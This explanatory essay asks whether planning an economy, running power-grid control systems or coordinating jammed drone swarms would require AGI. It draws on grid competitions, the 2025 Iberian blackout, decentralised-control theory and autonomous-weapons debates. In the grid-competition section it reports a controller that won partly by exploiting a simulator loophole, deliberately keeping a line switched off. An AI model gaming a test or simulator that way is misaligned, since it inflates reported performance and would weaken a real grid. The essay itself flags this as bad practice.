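These are single shops with no comparison group, and newer models may do much better. The shops also had advantages that a national planner would lack, since their suppliers quoted prices and everyone agreed that the aim was profit. The agents' weakness with dishonest customers matters most for planning, because a planner that allocated a whole country's steel would attract much more determined liars than a small office shop does.

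### Is AGI necessary or sufficient?

A planner doesn't need AGI to do the calculations. Fixed methods can already balance thousands of industries and find good plans for large parts of an economy, if people supply the data and the value judgments. A government that kept its engineers, managers and elections could run a planned economy with narrow software. It would probably plan better than the Soviet Union did with balance sheets, though nobody has tried it with modern computers.

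The answer changes if the AI has to replace all those people as well. It would have to decide whether to build a factory for a new drug, notice that customers had begun to use a product for something else, and judge which strange inventions were worth trying. New tasks would keep arising from every trade in the country, and a job like that does seem to need a general system. A collection of narrow services that could keep up with them would itself be general, like Drexler's. But this requirement comes from replacing everyone who thinks about production, and an AI that replaced every manager in a market economy would have to be just as general.

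AGI would not be sufficient either. Soviet planners had general intelligence, and so did the people in the factories who sent them false reports. A machine far more intelligent than those planners would calculate better and detect more of the falsehoods. It would still need trials to find out what people wanted from products they had never seen, and someone with the authority to decide how much each person's wants should count. If a country agreed on that and let its citizens refuse what the planner made, an AGI might plan quite well, in an economy that used experiments and something very like prices.

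## Would running a country's infrastructure control systems require AGI?

The people who run a power grid mostly agree that their aim is to keep the electricity on at a reasonable cost, so they avoid much of the argument that a planner of a whole economy would face. But they have far less time to act, because a grid can collapse in less than a minute, while a planner can take a week to change the price of steel.

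### From the sensor to the control room

A SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system consists of the computers and communication links that operators use to monitor and control power, water, gas and similar networks. In an electrical substation, for example, a sensor measures the current on a power line. A small computer nearby, called a remote terminal unit, sends this and other readings to a control room every few seconds. Software in the control room displays the readings on a map of the network and sounds an alarm if one passes a limit. If an operator decides to disconnect the line, she sends a command back to the substation that opens a circuit breaker.

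Local controllers run much of the equipment without the control room. A controller at a pumping station, for example, can start a pump when a tank runs low, even if its link to the operators has failed. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, groups these systems into levels. Sensors and other field devices are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, SCADA at level 2, site-wide monitoring at level 3 and business networks at levels 4 and 5. Companies typically use predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, away from the equipment.

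No country has a single system for an AI to run. The United States has about 3,000 electric utilities and 50,000 community water systems. In Spain, one company operates the high-voltage network, other companies run the local networks, and solar and wind farms have their own controllers. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) points out that grid control is often decentralised, while most earlier research assumed one AI in charge of everything. Putting a single AI in charge of a country's infrastructure would first require the owners' consent or a law that overrode them.

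### What is already automatic

A power grid has several layers of control, which differ mainly in how quickly they have to act.

| Layer | Usual timescale | What it does | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Milliseconds | Disconnect faulty or endangered equipment | Compare measurements with fixed limits |
| Frequency control | Seconds | Keeps generation equal to demand | Feedback formulas |
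| Dispatch | Minutes | Divides the work cheaply between power stations without overloading lines | Optimisation programs that operators supervise |
| Scheduling | A day ahead | Chooses which power stations to start | Markets and optimisation programs |
| Restoration | Hours | Rebuilds the network after a blackout | Plans that people carry out and adapt |

Frequency control shows how little a useful controller has to know. A European grid runs at 50 cycles per second. If people use more power than the stations produce, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency falls. Many generators respond by a simple rule:

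$$\Delta P = \frac{P_{\max}}{R} \cdot \frac{f_0 - f}{f_0}$$

Here ΔP is the extra power, P_max is the generator's full output, f₀ is the normal frequency and f is the measured one. R is a fixed setting, often 0.05. If the frequency falls from 50 to 49.9 hertz, a 500-megawatt generator adds 500 ÷ 0.05 × 0.002 = 20 megawatts. The generator responds without information about what caused the shortage or what other generators are doing. A central program then adjusts output over the next few minutes until the frequency is back to normal.

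Dispatch uses the same kind of mathematics as the workshop that made tables and chairs. Scheduling must also account for the high fixed cost of starting a power station, so grid operators, like airlines, use programs that find good plans rather than perfect ones.

Restoring power after a blackout depends most on people. Most power stations need electricity to start, so engineers begin with a few that can start without it, such as hydroelectric dams. They connect lines and customers gradually, because too much demand at once could stop the generators again. They also telephone power stations, send crews to broken equipment and change the plan when something doesn't work.

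Operators of water and gas networks have more time to respond. A water tank may hold several hours' supply, and a gas pipeline stores some gas as extra pressure, so a controller can often just start a pump at one level and stop it at another. But restoring gas can take much longer than restoring electricity, because technicians may have to visit every home to check that appliances are safe before they turn the supply back on.

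### Why unusual events are hard

Grid operators normally try to keep the network secure even if any one component fails. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 single failures to check, but 499,500 possible pairs of failures. At a tenth of a second per case, a computer could check the single failures in under two minutes, but the pairs would take about 14 hours, and the 166 million combinations of three would take more than six months.

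Wind and solar power make this worse because their output changes with the weather, so a check can soon be out of date. *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (Leyli-abadi, Picault and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to build faster AI substitutes for the usual simulations. Operators need the speed because they have to analyse many more cases in near real time.

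Narrow systems are enough to make the checking faster. Engineers can also rule out many pairs quickly, because two failures at opposite ends of a country often have little effect on each other. A more serious difficulty is that a simulation covers only what somebody put into it. If it has the wrong settings for ten thousand small solar installations, checking every pair won't reveal what happens when they all switch off together.

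### Learning to run a power network

In 2019, RTE, which operates France's high-voltage network, started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Entrants write a program that controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps. The program can change power stations' output, which is expensive, or reroute power almost for free by switching lines and rearranging connections inside substations. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload too.

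van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, describe the competitions up to 2023. Most winners used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

| Competition | New difficulty | Winning method |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A small grid with 14 substations | Two neural networks trained by reinforcement learning |
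| Spring 2020 | A grid with 36 substations and planned maintenance | A network that learned to judge the grid's layout after each action |
| NeurIPS 2020 | Sudden line outages, or unfamiliar amounts of renewable power | A network tuned by trial and selection, with simulation of its best suggestions |
| 2021 | Alarms to call a human operator | Hand-written rules combined with a neural network |
| 2022 | A grid with very little fossil fuel | Search in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program |
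| 2023 | The 2022 task again | A trained network combined with conventional optimisation |

The power-network competition at NeurIPS 2020, an AI conference, attracted more than 300 participants. Their programs could choose from over 70,000 switching actions, which allows almost five billion two-action sequences. According to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), a program scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching a program that did nothing, and 80 for completing a week. It could earn another 20 points by reducing operating costs.

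A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both parts, scoring 59.26 for coping with outages and 51.06 for coping with different amounts of renewable power. The runner-up in the renewable part scored 49.32 without any learning, by simulating a list of 200 promising actions and choosing from them. The learned programs also simulated their best suggestions before acting, so the winner didn't rely on its neural network alone. In some weeks, every program failed. These were mostly winter weeks in one part and weeks with a lot of renewable power in the other.

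An AlphaZero-style search program has since nearly solved the smallest grid, which has 14 substations. In *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026), the program kept the grid running for an average of 98.43% of a four-week test, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. It learned fastest when its only input was the load on each line.

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that reached the top five in the 2026 competition without a learned decision rule. It used approximate formulas and optimisation to find candidate actions, simulated their effects over the next ten minutes and chose the best. On a grid with 186 lines, it completed 189 of the 208 final test weeks and made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds. Earlier versions included neural networks and other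 learned parts, but these gave no detectable benefit.

Part of this result came from a loophole. The simulator cancels a sudden outage in a region if one of certain lines there is already off, so the controller deliberately kept a line off. In the team's own tests, the controller completed 706 of 764 weeks with this trick, 679 without it, and 152 when it did nothing. The trick explains only a small part of its success, but it would be bad practice on a real grid, where switching off a line removes a spare route.

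These programs handle a difficult control problem well, and none of them can do anything else. But the competitions make the job easier in one important way, by letting the programs see the state of the whole grid. The companies that run real grids don't see everything their customers have connected.

### Language models in the control room

Language models could help with the parts of the job that simulators don't handle, such as reading reports and deciding which study to run. In *GridMind*, Jin and Kim (2025) connected several models to conventional grid software. An engineer types a request, such as to check what happens if any single line fails, and the model runs the right program and explains the result. All the models they tested gave correct answers, and smaller ones did about as well as larger ones, probably because the conventional software did the calculations.

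Other projects leave more of the decision to the model. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a group of language-model agents that fix overloads and similar problems by switching lines, scheduling batteries and asking customers to use less power. The paper presents the system as exploratory rather than finished, and the design puts reasoning and coordination ahead of finding the provably best action.

Tests published in 2026 show where such agents still have trouble. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the most dangerous pairs of failures on a 39-bus test grid with a limited number of checks. Some agents wasted checks on pairs they had already tried. In *PowerBench* (2026), leading models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled to compare several. Many of the failures came after the model had found the evidence it needed, so better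 search alone wouldn't have fixed them.

*RestoreBench* (2026) tests models in conditions closer to an emergency. It contains 46 snapshots of a grid for which the usual power-flow calculation finds no solution, and a model has to change the snapshot until the calculation finds one. The seven models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Models that could act and check the results did better than those that only answered as chatbots. The failures included invalid actions, badly formatted output and running out of time. A human can correct badly formatted output during a study, but in a live emergency it could prevent any command from going out.

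### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most significant power system event in Europe in more than two decades in *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025). Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

The cause was excessive voltage, which had never before led to a blackout on this scale in Europe. Lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can lower it by absorbing *reactive power*, which is power that moves back and forth without doing useful work.

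According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the voltage began to vary noticeably at 10:30. Power then started to oscillate across the network, and the operators followed a protocol that France and Spain had agreed for such oscillations. The protocol stopped them but also raised the voltage, though not beyond the permitted range. The oscillations had sometimes pushed the voltage so low that the operators had to disconnect reactors. By 12:32 they needed the reactors again, but only about 58% of the capacity was connected, and people had to switch the rest by hand.

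| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 MW disconnect around Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Many solar and wind farms couldn't help because they absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. For example, a solar farm that absorbs 10 units while producing 100 MW absorbs only 5 when it cuts its output to 50 MW, even if the voltage is already too high. Conventional power stations were supposed to help, but some did less than the rules required and lost no money as a result.

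The automatic defences then cut off customers, the normal remedy when generators fail. This couldn't stop the collapse, because with fewer customers the lines carried less power, which tends to raise the voltage. The emergency therefore met the condition that a task require a change of method.

A more general controller would have had 24 seconds between the first of these disconnections and the loss of the lines to France. It could hardly have worked out a new method, persuaded hundreds of owners to use it and carried it out in that time. But a simple controller that connected a reactor whenever the voltage passed a limit could have acted within seconds, as could solar farms that adjusted to the voltage. ENTSO-E recommends better voltage control, corrected protection settings and defence plans that allow for fast voltage changes, and says these solutions are already technically feasible.

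General intelligence might have helped more in the months and years before the event. An AI that read every connection agreement and compared it with how the equipment behaved could have found generators whose protection settings broke the rules. It might also have noticed that the remedy for oscillations would use up the remaining safety margin for voltage. But the engineers and regulators had general intelligence too, and the dangerous combination is much easier to pick out afterward. Even a correct warning would have helped only if someone had the power to make the owners change their settings.

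The blackout also shows that a narrow controller can be designed for the wrong emergency. The programs in the grid competitions mostly relieve overloaded lines, but some of the trouble in Spain came from lines that carried too little power.

### Whose supply is cut?

When a grid doesn't have enough power for everyone, operators disconnect some customers to keep the rest of the grid running, which is called *load shedding*. The fastest kind is automatic. In continental Europe, relays begin to disconnect groups of customers when the frequency falls to about 49 cycles per second. There is no time to decide then who should lose power, so the network companies have to choose the groups beforehand, under rules from governments and regulators.

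A program can easily choose which districts lose power once somebody has decided how bad each cut is. Suppose a city has to save 100 MW for four hours, and each of its four districts uses 100 MW. The council rates the harm of cutting each district for an hour at 2, 3, 3 and 4. Cutting the first district for all four hours does the least total harm by these ratings, at 8. If the districts take turns, the total is 2 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 12. So a program that minimises the total will pick the same district every time, and if the ratings are based on lost income, that will probably be the poorest one. Taking turns is fairer but does 50% more harm by the council's ratings, and nobody can calculate whether the fairness is worth it.

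New questions of this kind keep arising during a long shortage. In the Texas freeze of February 2021, the grid operator ordered local utilities to cut as much as 20,000 MW, and the utilities chose which customers to disconnect. They spared lines that served hospitals and other essential services, so people who shared a line with a hospital kept their heating while others went without it for days. Some utilities also cut power to equipment that supplied gas to power stations, because its owners hadn't registered it as essential.

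A more general AI could have helped with the gas equipment by tracing which customers the power stations depended on. It could also have found people who relied on medical devices at home. But how to rank a hospital, a factory and a cold house is a question of authority, like the dispute over the town's empty plot. Governments can settle much of the ranking in advance and have a narrow controller apply it, so the controller doesn't have to resolve the conflict between values.

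### Predictable controllers or broader ones?

Regulators and security agencies generally want controllers that behave predictably. In the joint guidance, CISA and the other agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for this kind of equipment. They warn that language models can invent information and may respond too slowly, and that a model can become less accurate as the equipment changes. They advise owners to check whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI. If owners do use AI, the agencies advise them to limit how much it actively controls without a human involved and to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.

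Narrow controllers are also easier to certify. To show with 95% confidence that a device fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies, a tester needs about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. That is practical for a relay, because an engineer can list the currents and voltages it might meet. Nobody knows what realistic trials would be for a controller that also reads emails and rewrites its own procedures. The joint guidance is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act will require makers of such systems to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight.

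Human oversight also has weaknesses. The agencies warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, and that false alarms can distract them. A person who must approve an action within two seconds provides little oversight.

The argument for broader systems is that running infrastructure is becoming harder for people. Van der Sar and colleagues cite projections that energy use in the Netherlands will grow by 30% from 2024 to 2033, while the share of controllable energy sources falls by about 40%. Operators often solve problems from experience, which is less useful when the grid behaves in new ways. Infrastructure systems also depend on each other. The San Francisco power cut, for example, left robotaxis waiting for human help. A controller that covers only electricity can miss such connections. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes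 a move from models that only forecast or optimise towards agents that combine knowledge of the grid with conventional software over many steps.

Both arguments are reasonable, and they mostly concern different layers. A broad system could study unusual combinations of failures, check owners' settings and suggest new rules, while simple devices kept opening breakers and balancing the frequency. Engineers could test each new rule before a controller used it. This would provide much of the benefit without giving one AI direct control of every network, which could let a single mistake spread to systems that are now separate.

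Fixed methods already handle most of the routine work, judging by the three questions asked about the town's plot. People still do the repair and invention, such as rebuilding a grid after a kind of blackout nobody has seen before, and they have the right to decide who goes without power. Running the control systems doesn't require AGI as long as people keep doing that work. An AI that also replaced the engineers and restoration crews would need to be much more general, and would probably need robots too. Even then, it couldn't connect a reactor that nobody had installed, or order a private owner to change a setting unless the law allowed it.

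## Would coordinating a drone swarm under radio jamming require AGI?

Drones under radio jamming may get no messages from their operator or from each other, so each has to act on what its own sensors detect. Human searchers whose radios failed would manage by using common sense and guessing what their teammates were doing. Drones may seem to need general intelligence to do the same.

### What jamming takes away

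Jamming uses radio noise to drown out other signals. It can cut a drone's link to its operator, and most of today's drones need a person to fly them. Without that link they usually fall or drift off course, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Jamming can also block satellite positioning, so a drone has to estimate its position from its own sensors. It can also stop messages between drones, which makes coordination hard even if each drone flies well alone.

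Suppose ten drones have to search ten areas for people missing after a flood. If each picks an area at random, the chance that no drone picks a particular area is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%, so the drones cover about 6.5 areas on average. If each drone is assigned a different area before take-off, they cover all ten without sending a message.

This rule works less well when some drones are lost. If three crash on the way, the other seven still search their own areas, but they can't tell which three areas were missed. With radios, they could find out and send three drones there on a second pass. Without radios, they could follow a longer rule in which each drone that finishes an area moves on to the next number, going from area 10 back to area 1. The table shows the average number of areas covered if three randomly chosen drones crash before they search anything.

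| Method | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice on every pass | 5.2 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 9.5 |
| Agreed rule, no radio | 7 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Agreed rule, with radio | 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without radios, the drones may need four passes instead of two, and they waste much of the extra flying on areas that another drone has already searched. More intelligence wouldn't help much, because the drones lack information about which ones crashed. Ten copies of the same AGI with the same information might even all decide to search the same area. They would need something to tell them apart, such as their numbers, and would probably end up with a rule like the one the engineers wrote.

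### Coordinating without a leader

In 1987 the computer graphics researcher Craig Reynolds showed that simulated birds could flock by following three rules: avoid hitting neighbours, match their speed and direction, and stay close to them. No bird leads or has information about the whole flock. In 2018 Gábor Vásárhelyi and colleagues in Hungary flew 30 real drones outdoors with more elaborate rules of this kind. Those drones used satellite positioning and radioed their positions to each other, so under jamming each would have to detect its neighbours in some other way. Flocking rules also only keep a group together and prevent collisions, and don't determine which drone does which job.

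Drones can divide up tasks by auction. Each drone bids on a task according to how easily it could do the job, and the best bid wins. Suppose drone A is 2 km from a flooded school and 3 km from a flooded farm, while drone B is 4 km from the school and 9 km from the farm. If the drones auction the school first, A wins it and B gets the farm, and they fly 11 km in total. Sending A to the farm and B to the school would take 7 km. A simple auction can miss the best plan, but it is quick, and the drones can run it without an auctioneer by passing on the best bids they have received. In 2009, Han-Lim Choi, Luc Brunet and Jonathan How described a method like this that, under certain assumptions, always achieves at least half of the best possible score. If jamming stops the messages halfway through, two drones may both go to the school, which is wasteful but not usually a disaster.

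A newer approach is to train the drones together and run them separately. In a simulator, the training program has access to everything that happens and adjusts every drone's neural network to raise the group's score. In flight, each network uses only its own drone's sensor readings, so the drones can coordinate without radio. One such method, QMIX, which Tabish Rashid and colleagues published in 2018, learned to control small groups of units in the video game StarCraft II. However, the drones may not have learned how to handle a situation that never came up in the simulator.

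### Why the best plan is so hard to find

Researchers describe problems like this as *decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes*, or DEC-POMDPs. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) defines one as a list of seven things:

$$\langle I, S, \vec{A}, T, R, \vec{\Omega}, O \rangle$$

I is the set of agents, such as the ten drones. S is the set of possible states of the world, including where the drones and the missing people are. A contains each agent's possible actions, and T gives the probability that a set of actions turns one state into another. R is the reward, which the whole group shares. Ω (omega) contains the things each agent might observe, and O gives the probability of each observation. The agents have to choose their policies beforehand so as to get the highest expected total reward over h steps:

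$$\max_{\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_n} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h} r_t\right]$$

Here r is the reward at each step, and each policy π (pi) picks an agent's actions based only on what that agent has observed so far.

The number of possible plans grows extremely fast with the number of steps. Suppose two drones each choose between two moves at every step and then see one of two things. For three steps, a drone's plan has to cover 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations, so each drone has 2^7 = 128 possible plans, and there are 16,384 pairs of plans. For ten steps, the number of pairs has more than 600 digits. A single controller that received both drones' observations could avoid much of the work of comparing plans by updating an estimate of the situation and choosing the best moves from it. Separate drones can't simply do the same, because each one's best move depends on what the other has seen and will do.

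In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first presented in 2000), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved that this difference is real. They studied how hard it is to decide whether any plan can reach a given expected reward when a mission has fewer steps than possible states.

| Who decides | What they observe | Complexity | Time in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
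| One controller | Everything | P-complete | Polynomial |
| One controller | Part of the situation | PSPACE-complete | Exponential with known exact methods |
| Two or more separate agents | Each its own part | NEXP-complete | Probably doubly exponential |

NEXP is like NP, except that checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. The NEXP-complete problems are the hardest problems in NEXP. Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method can solve them, whereas one might still exist for NP-complete problems.

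The proof uses a puzzle about covering a square grid with tiles when only certain types may lie next to each other. Bernstein and colleagues turn it into a game for two agents. Each agent privately receives one position in the grid and has to name a tile for it without knowing the other's position. They lose a point if their answers clash, for example by putting two incompatible tiles side by side. They can be certain of never losing a point only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole grid. The grid can be enormous even if its description is short, since 20 binary digits are enough to specify a side length of a million squares.

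The result applies to any program, so even an AGI couldn't quickly find the best plan for every such problem, and the result doesn't show that jammed drones need AGI. A very intelligent engineer or AGI might find shortcuts for the missions that actually arise, but the drones could then use those shortcuts without being intelligent themselves.

Drones, like delivery firms, can usually manage with a plan that isn't the best, so the result doesn't show that coordination is hopeless either. The search rule for the ten areas took no computing, and after three passes it left less than a tenth of one area unsearched on average.

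### Tests on American ranges

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme to let existing unmanned aircraft work together when communications are poor. DARPA (2018) reported that in tests that year, the aircraft navigated and searched together without communications or satellite positioning. They handled both planned targets and targets that appeared during the flight, while facing simulated air defences.

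The final demonstration, in the Arizona desert in February 2019, combined six real aircraft with up to 14 simulated ones. DARPA (2019) said they carried out their objectives even when communications were offline. Shephard Media's *CODE demos autonomy and collaboration* adds that a human commander supervised them at first, and that they followed the intent of the mission plan when the links failed. It describes their communication as minimal, so the drones may still have had some contact with each other in some tests.

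A second programme, OFFSET, focused on larger swarms and how people can direct them. It aimed to let small infantry units use 250 or more flying and ground robots in cities, according to DARPA's *OFFSET*. Overt Defense's *DARPA Runs Final Test for OFFSET Program Drone Swarm* (2021) reports that the sixth and last field experiment, at Fort Campbell, used over 100.

DARPA funded both programmes, and much of this evidence comes from DARPA's own accounts, so it doesn't independently measure how well the systems would do against a real opponent. But the systems that flew in these tests were narrow AI.

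### Swarms in the war in Ukraine

Reports from Ukraine are harder to interpret, partly because people use the word "swarm" for any large attack. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war. An attack by three hundred drones that each follow a separate route involves no coordination in flight.

In February 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, now Ukraine's defence minister, said that a dozen Ukrainian companies were working on swarms and that the first should enter service by the end of the year. Some small systems did enter service by then. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, reprinted from The Economist, describes one called Pasika, whose drones fly themselves to an area and wait there, in radio contact with each other, until an operator instructs them. A soldier who uses Pasika told The Economist that it was highly effective.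 Another company, Swarmer, reportedly had its first success in September 2025 with three drones under one operator, and says it has tested groups of up to 25. Some Ukrainian analysts thought that mature swarms of tens of drones were still two or three years away, mainly because radio networks for larger groups are hard to build.

Officials and makers were also fairly cautious about swarms in May 2026. The head of the defence ministry's AI centre told AFP that swarms were still being tested. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company builds autonomy for drones, called them "totally overhyped" in the same AFP report, published by The Standard as *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*. Swarmer's chief executive, Alex Fink, said his company had been deploying early swarm technology in combat since April 2024, but that people still had to judge what was a valid target.

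Carrying supplies is the use most like the flood search. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026) reported that one battalion had doubled its cargo deliveries within a month by flying drones in groups. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes that avoid collisions. The drones fly without satellite positioning, and the operator takes over only in the last minutes. The ministry gives no comparison with other units, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the software. It also credits secure communications, so the drones resist jamming partly by keeping their radio links.

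Russian claims go further. An article in the Russian defence ministry's magazine, summarised in TASS's *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses*, says that swarms of 20 to 30 drones divided roles among themselves in February 2026 and overloaded Ukrainian defences by 300–400%. This is one side's wartime claim about its own weapons, and the percentage is hard to interpret. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) found no publicly verifiable evidence that another much-advertised Russian swarm system, from the company Kronshtadt, had ever been in use.

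The V2U, a different Russian drone, is a more serious case. Bondar concludes that it is "likely" fully autonomous, because Ukrainian specialists found no means of contact with an operator in recent examples. Groups of six or seven have flown in formation and seemed to react when one was lost. They may recognise each other by painted markings, which would let them coordinate without radio, but Bondar says this is an inference. The Economist's article presents it as fact. If the article is also right that the drones take jobs in a fixed order, they follow a simple rule, and one that loses sight of the drone ahead of it in that order may act out of turn.

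According to the later CSIS analysis, which Bondar also co-wrote, nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest with the V2U. The two publications are hard to reconcile unless "end-to-end" means more than flying and choosing targets independently. Either way, there is good evidence that small groups of drones can share simple jobs, much weaker evidence that groups can coordinate entirely without radio, and no sign that either needs AGI.

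### An opponent who learns

Unlike a flood, a human opponent can study the search pattern. If the opponent works out that each drone always moves on to the next number, they can exploit that rule. Engineers can prepare for some of this by having the drones vary their choices at random or switch between several rules. CODE's aircraft dealt with threats that appeared without warning, but its developers had expected some to appear, and the drones would need a new rule to handle a kind of tactic that nobody had expected.

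Whether this task meets the condition of changing methods depends on how long it lasts. A small drone's flight may be over in less than an hour, and engineers can change the software before the next one. Over a campaign of several months, the methods do change, but people invent most of the new ones. Bondar describes volunteer engineers and private drone schools in Russia that revise designs and training in response to reports from the front. Kronshtadt sells a system that automatically retrains image-recognition networks on a user's own recordings. Retraining could help a drone recognise vehicles under new camouflage, but it wouldn't show whether those vehicles still mattered.

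An AI that replaced those engineers would need to be much more general, but it could revise the rules on the ground between flights, so the drones could stay narrow.

### When the mission no longer makes sense

Suppose the drones are carrying medicine to a field hospital when jamming cuts off their radio contact, and the hospital moves while they are in the air. A drone that keeps to the intent of its plan will deliver the medicine to an empty field. A human courier might see the tyre tracks, ask a farmer and find the new site. The drones could need almost any kind of knowledge to do the same.

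As with driving, a narrow system can often manage by responding cautiously. The drones could turn back if they didn't recognise the hospital. Some medicine would arrive late, and whether that is acceptable depends on the patients. Caution is easier for a drone than for a car, because a drone can usually fly home, while a car that stops may block a railway crossing. AGI might complete more of these missions, but a swarm doesn't need it if its users can accept that some missions will fail.

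### Who decides on the use of force?

Under the law of war, attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians and must not attack soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. They must also call off an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no agreed way to weigh destroying a bridge against civilian deaths, so this last judgement involves conflicting values as well as facts.

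Current image recognition falls well short of this. Bondar writes that the V2U picks out objects by contrast, shape and motion and doesn't really classify them. In one reported case from May 2025, a group of seven drones left its planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, and then attacked. Coordination made this worse, because the drones acted together when none of them could judge what they had detected.

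The usual approach is to have a person choose the targets, but jamming can cut that person off from the drones. Before launch, people can limit where, when and against what the drones may act, and a narrow program can enforce those limits. But civilians may enter the area after the link has failed. The commander therefore has to decide in advance whether drones that lose the link should hold back or attack.

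Governments disagree about which choices the law should allow. American policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It requires appropriate human judgement but does not ban such weapons. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update to the policy within 90 days. CSIS wants the definition to include software that assigns targets to other weapons, and warns that Russia is learning from combat while the United States deliberates. Ukrainian officials stress that swarms could save their soldiers' lives.

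The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. It cites a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon at a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

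The conference works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. The delegates agreed to work out an instrument by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement. The physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, complains in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* that states have agreed only to talk for a 14th year "while these weapons enable atrocities".

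AGI might eventually recognise a surrendering soldier more reliably than a frightened human would, which is an argument for using it. But a system that could invent its own methods might be harder to predict, and so more likely to fall under the ban the Red Cross proposes. Better judgement wouldn't settle who has the right to decide or who is responsible for a mistake. A government that wants a person to approve each attack has to accept that jamming will sometimes prevent its drones from attacking, however intelligent they are.

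## How general are the AI systems of 2026?

Nobody can list all the tasks a general system should handle, so researchers test a sample of abilities and infer the rest. The leading models of 2026 write software, prove theorems and operate other programs. How general these models look depends heavily on which abilities researchers test and how they combine the results.

### Ten abilities at ten points each

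Hendrycks and colleagues' *A Definition of AGI* bases its list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology, which groups human mental abilities by which test scores tend to rise and fall together. One version of the theory has 16 broad groups. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory groups, such as smell, touch and the sense of movement. They turned the rest into ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a system with all 100 points would count as AGI.

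| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understand a long passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
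| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of somebody met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape can't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text or react to a signal quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

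A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain came from images and sound, where GPT-4 had scored zero. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics. A later model that proved new theorems would gain no points there, because the definition compares AI with a well-educated adult, not with the best mathematician alive. The total therefore can't reflect some of the most striking progress since 2025.

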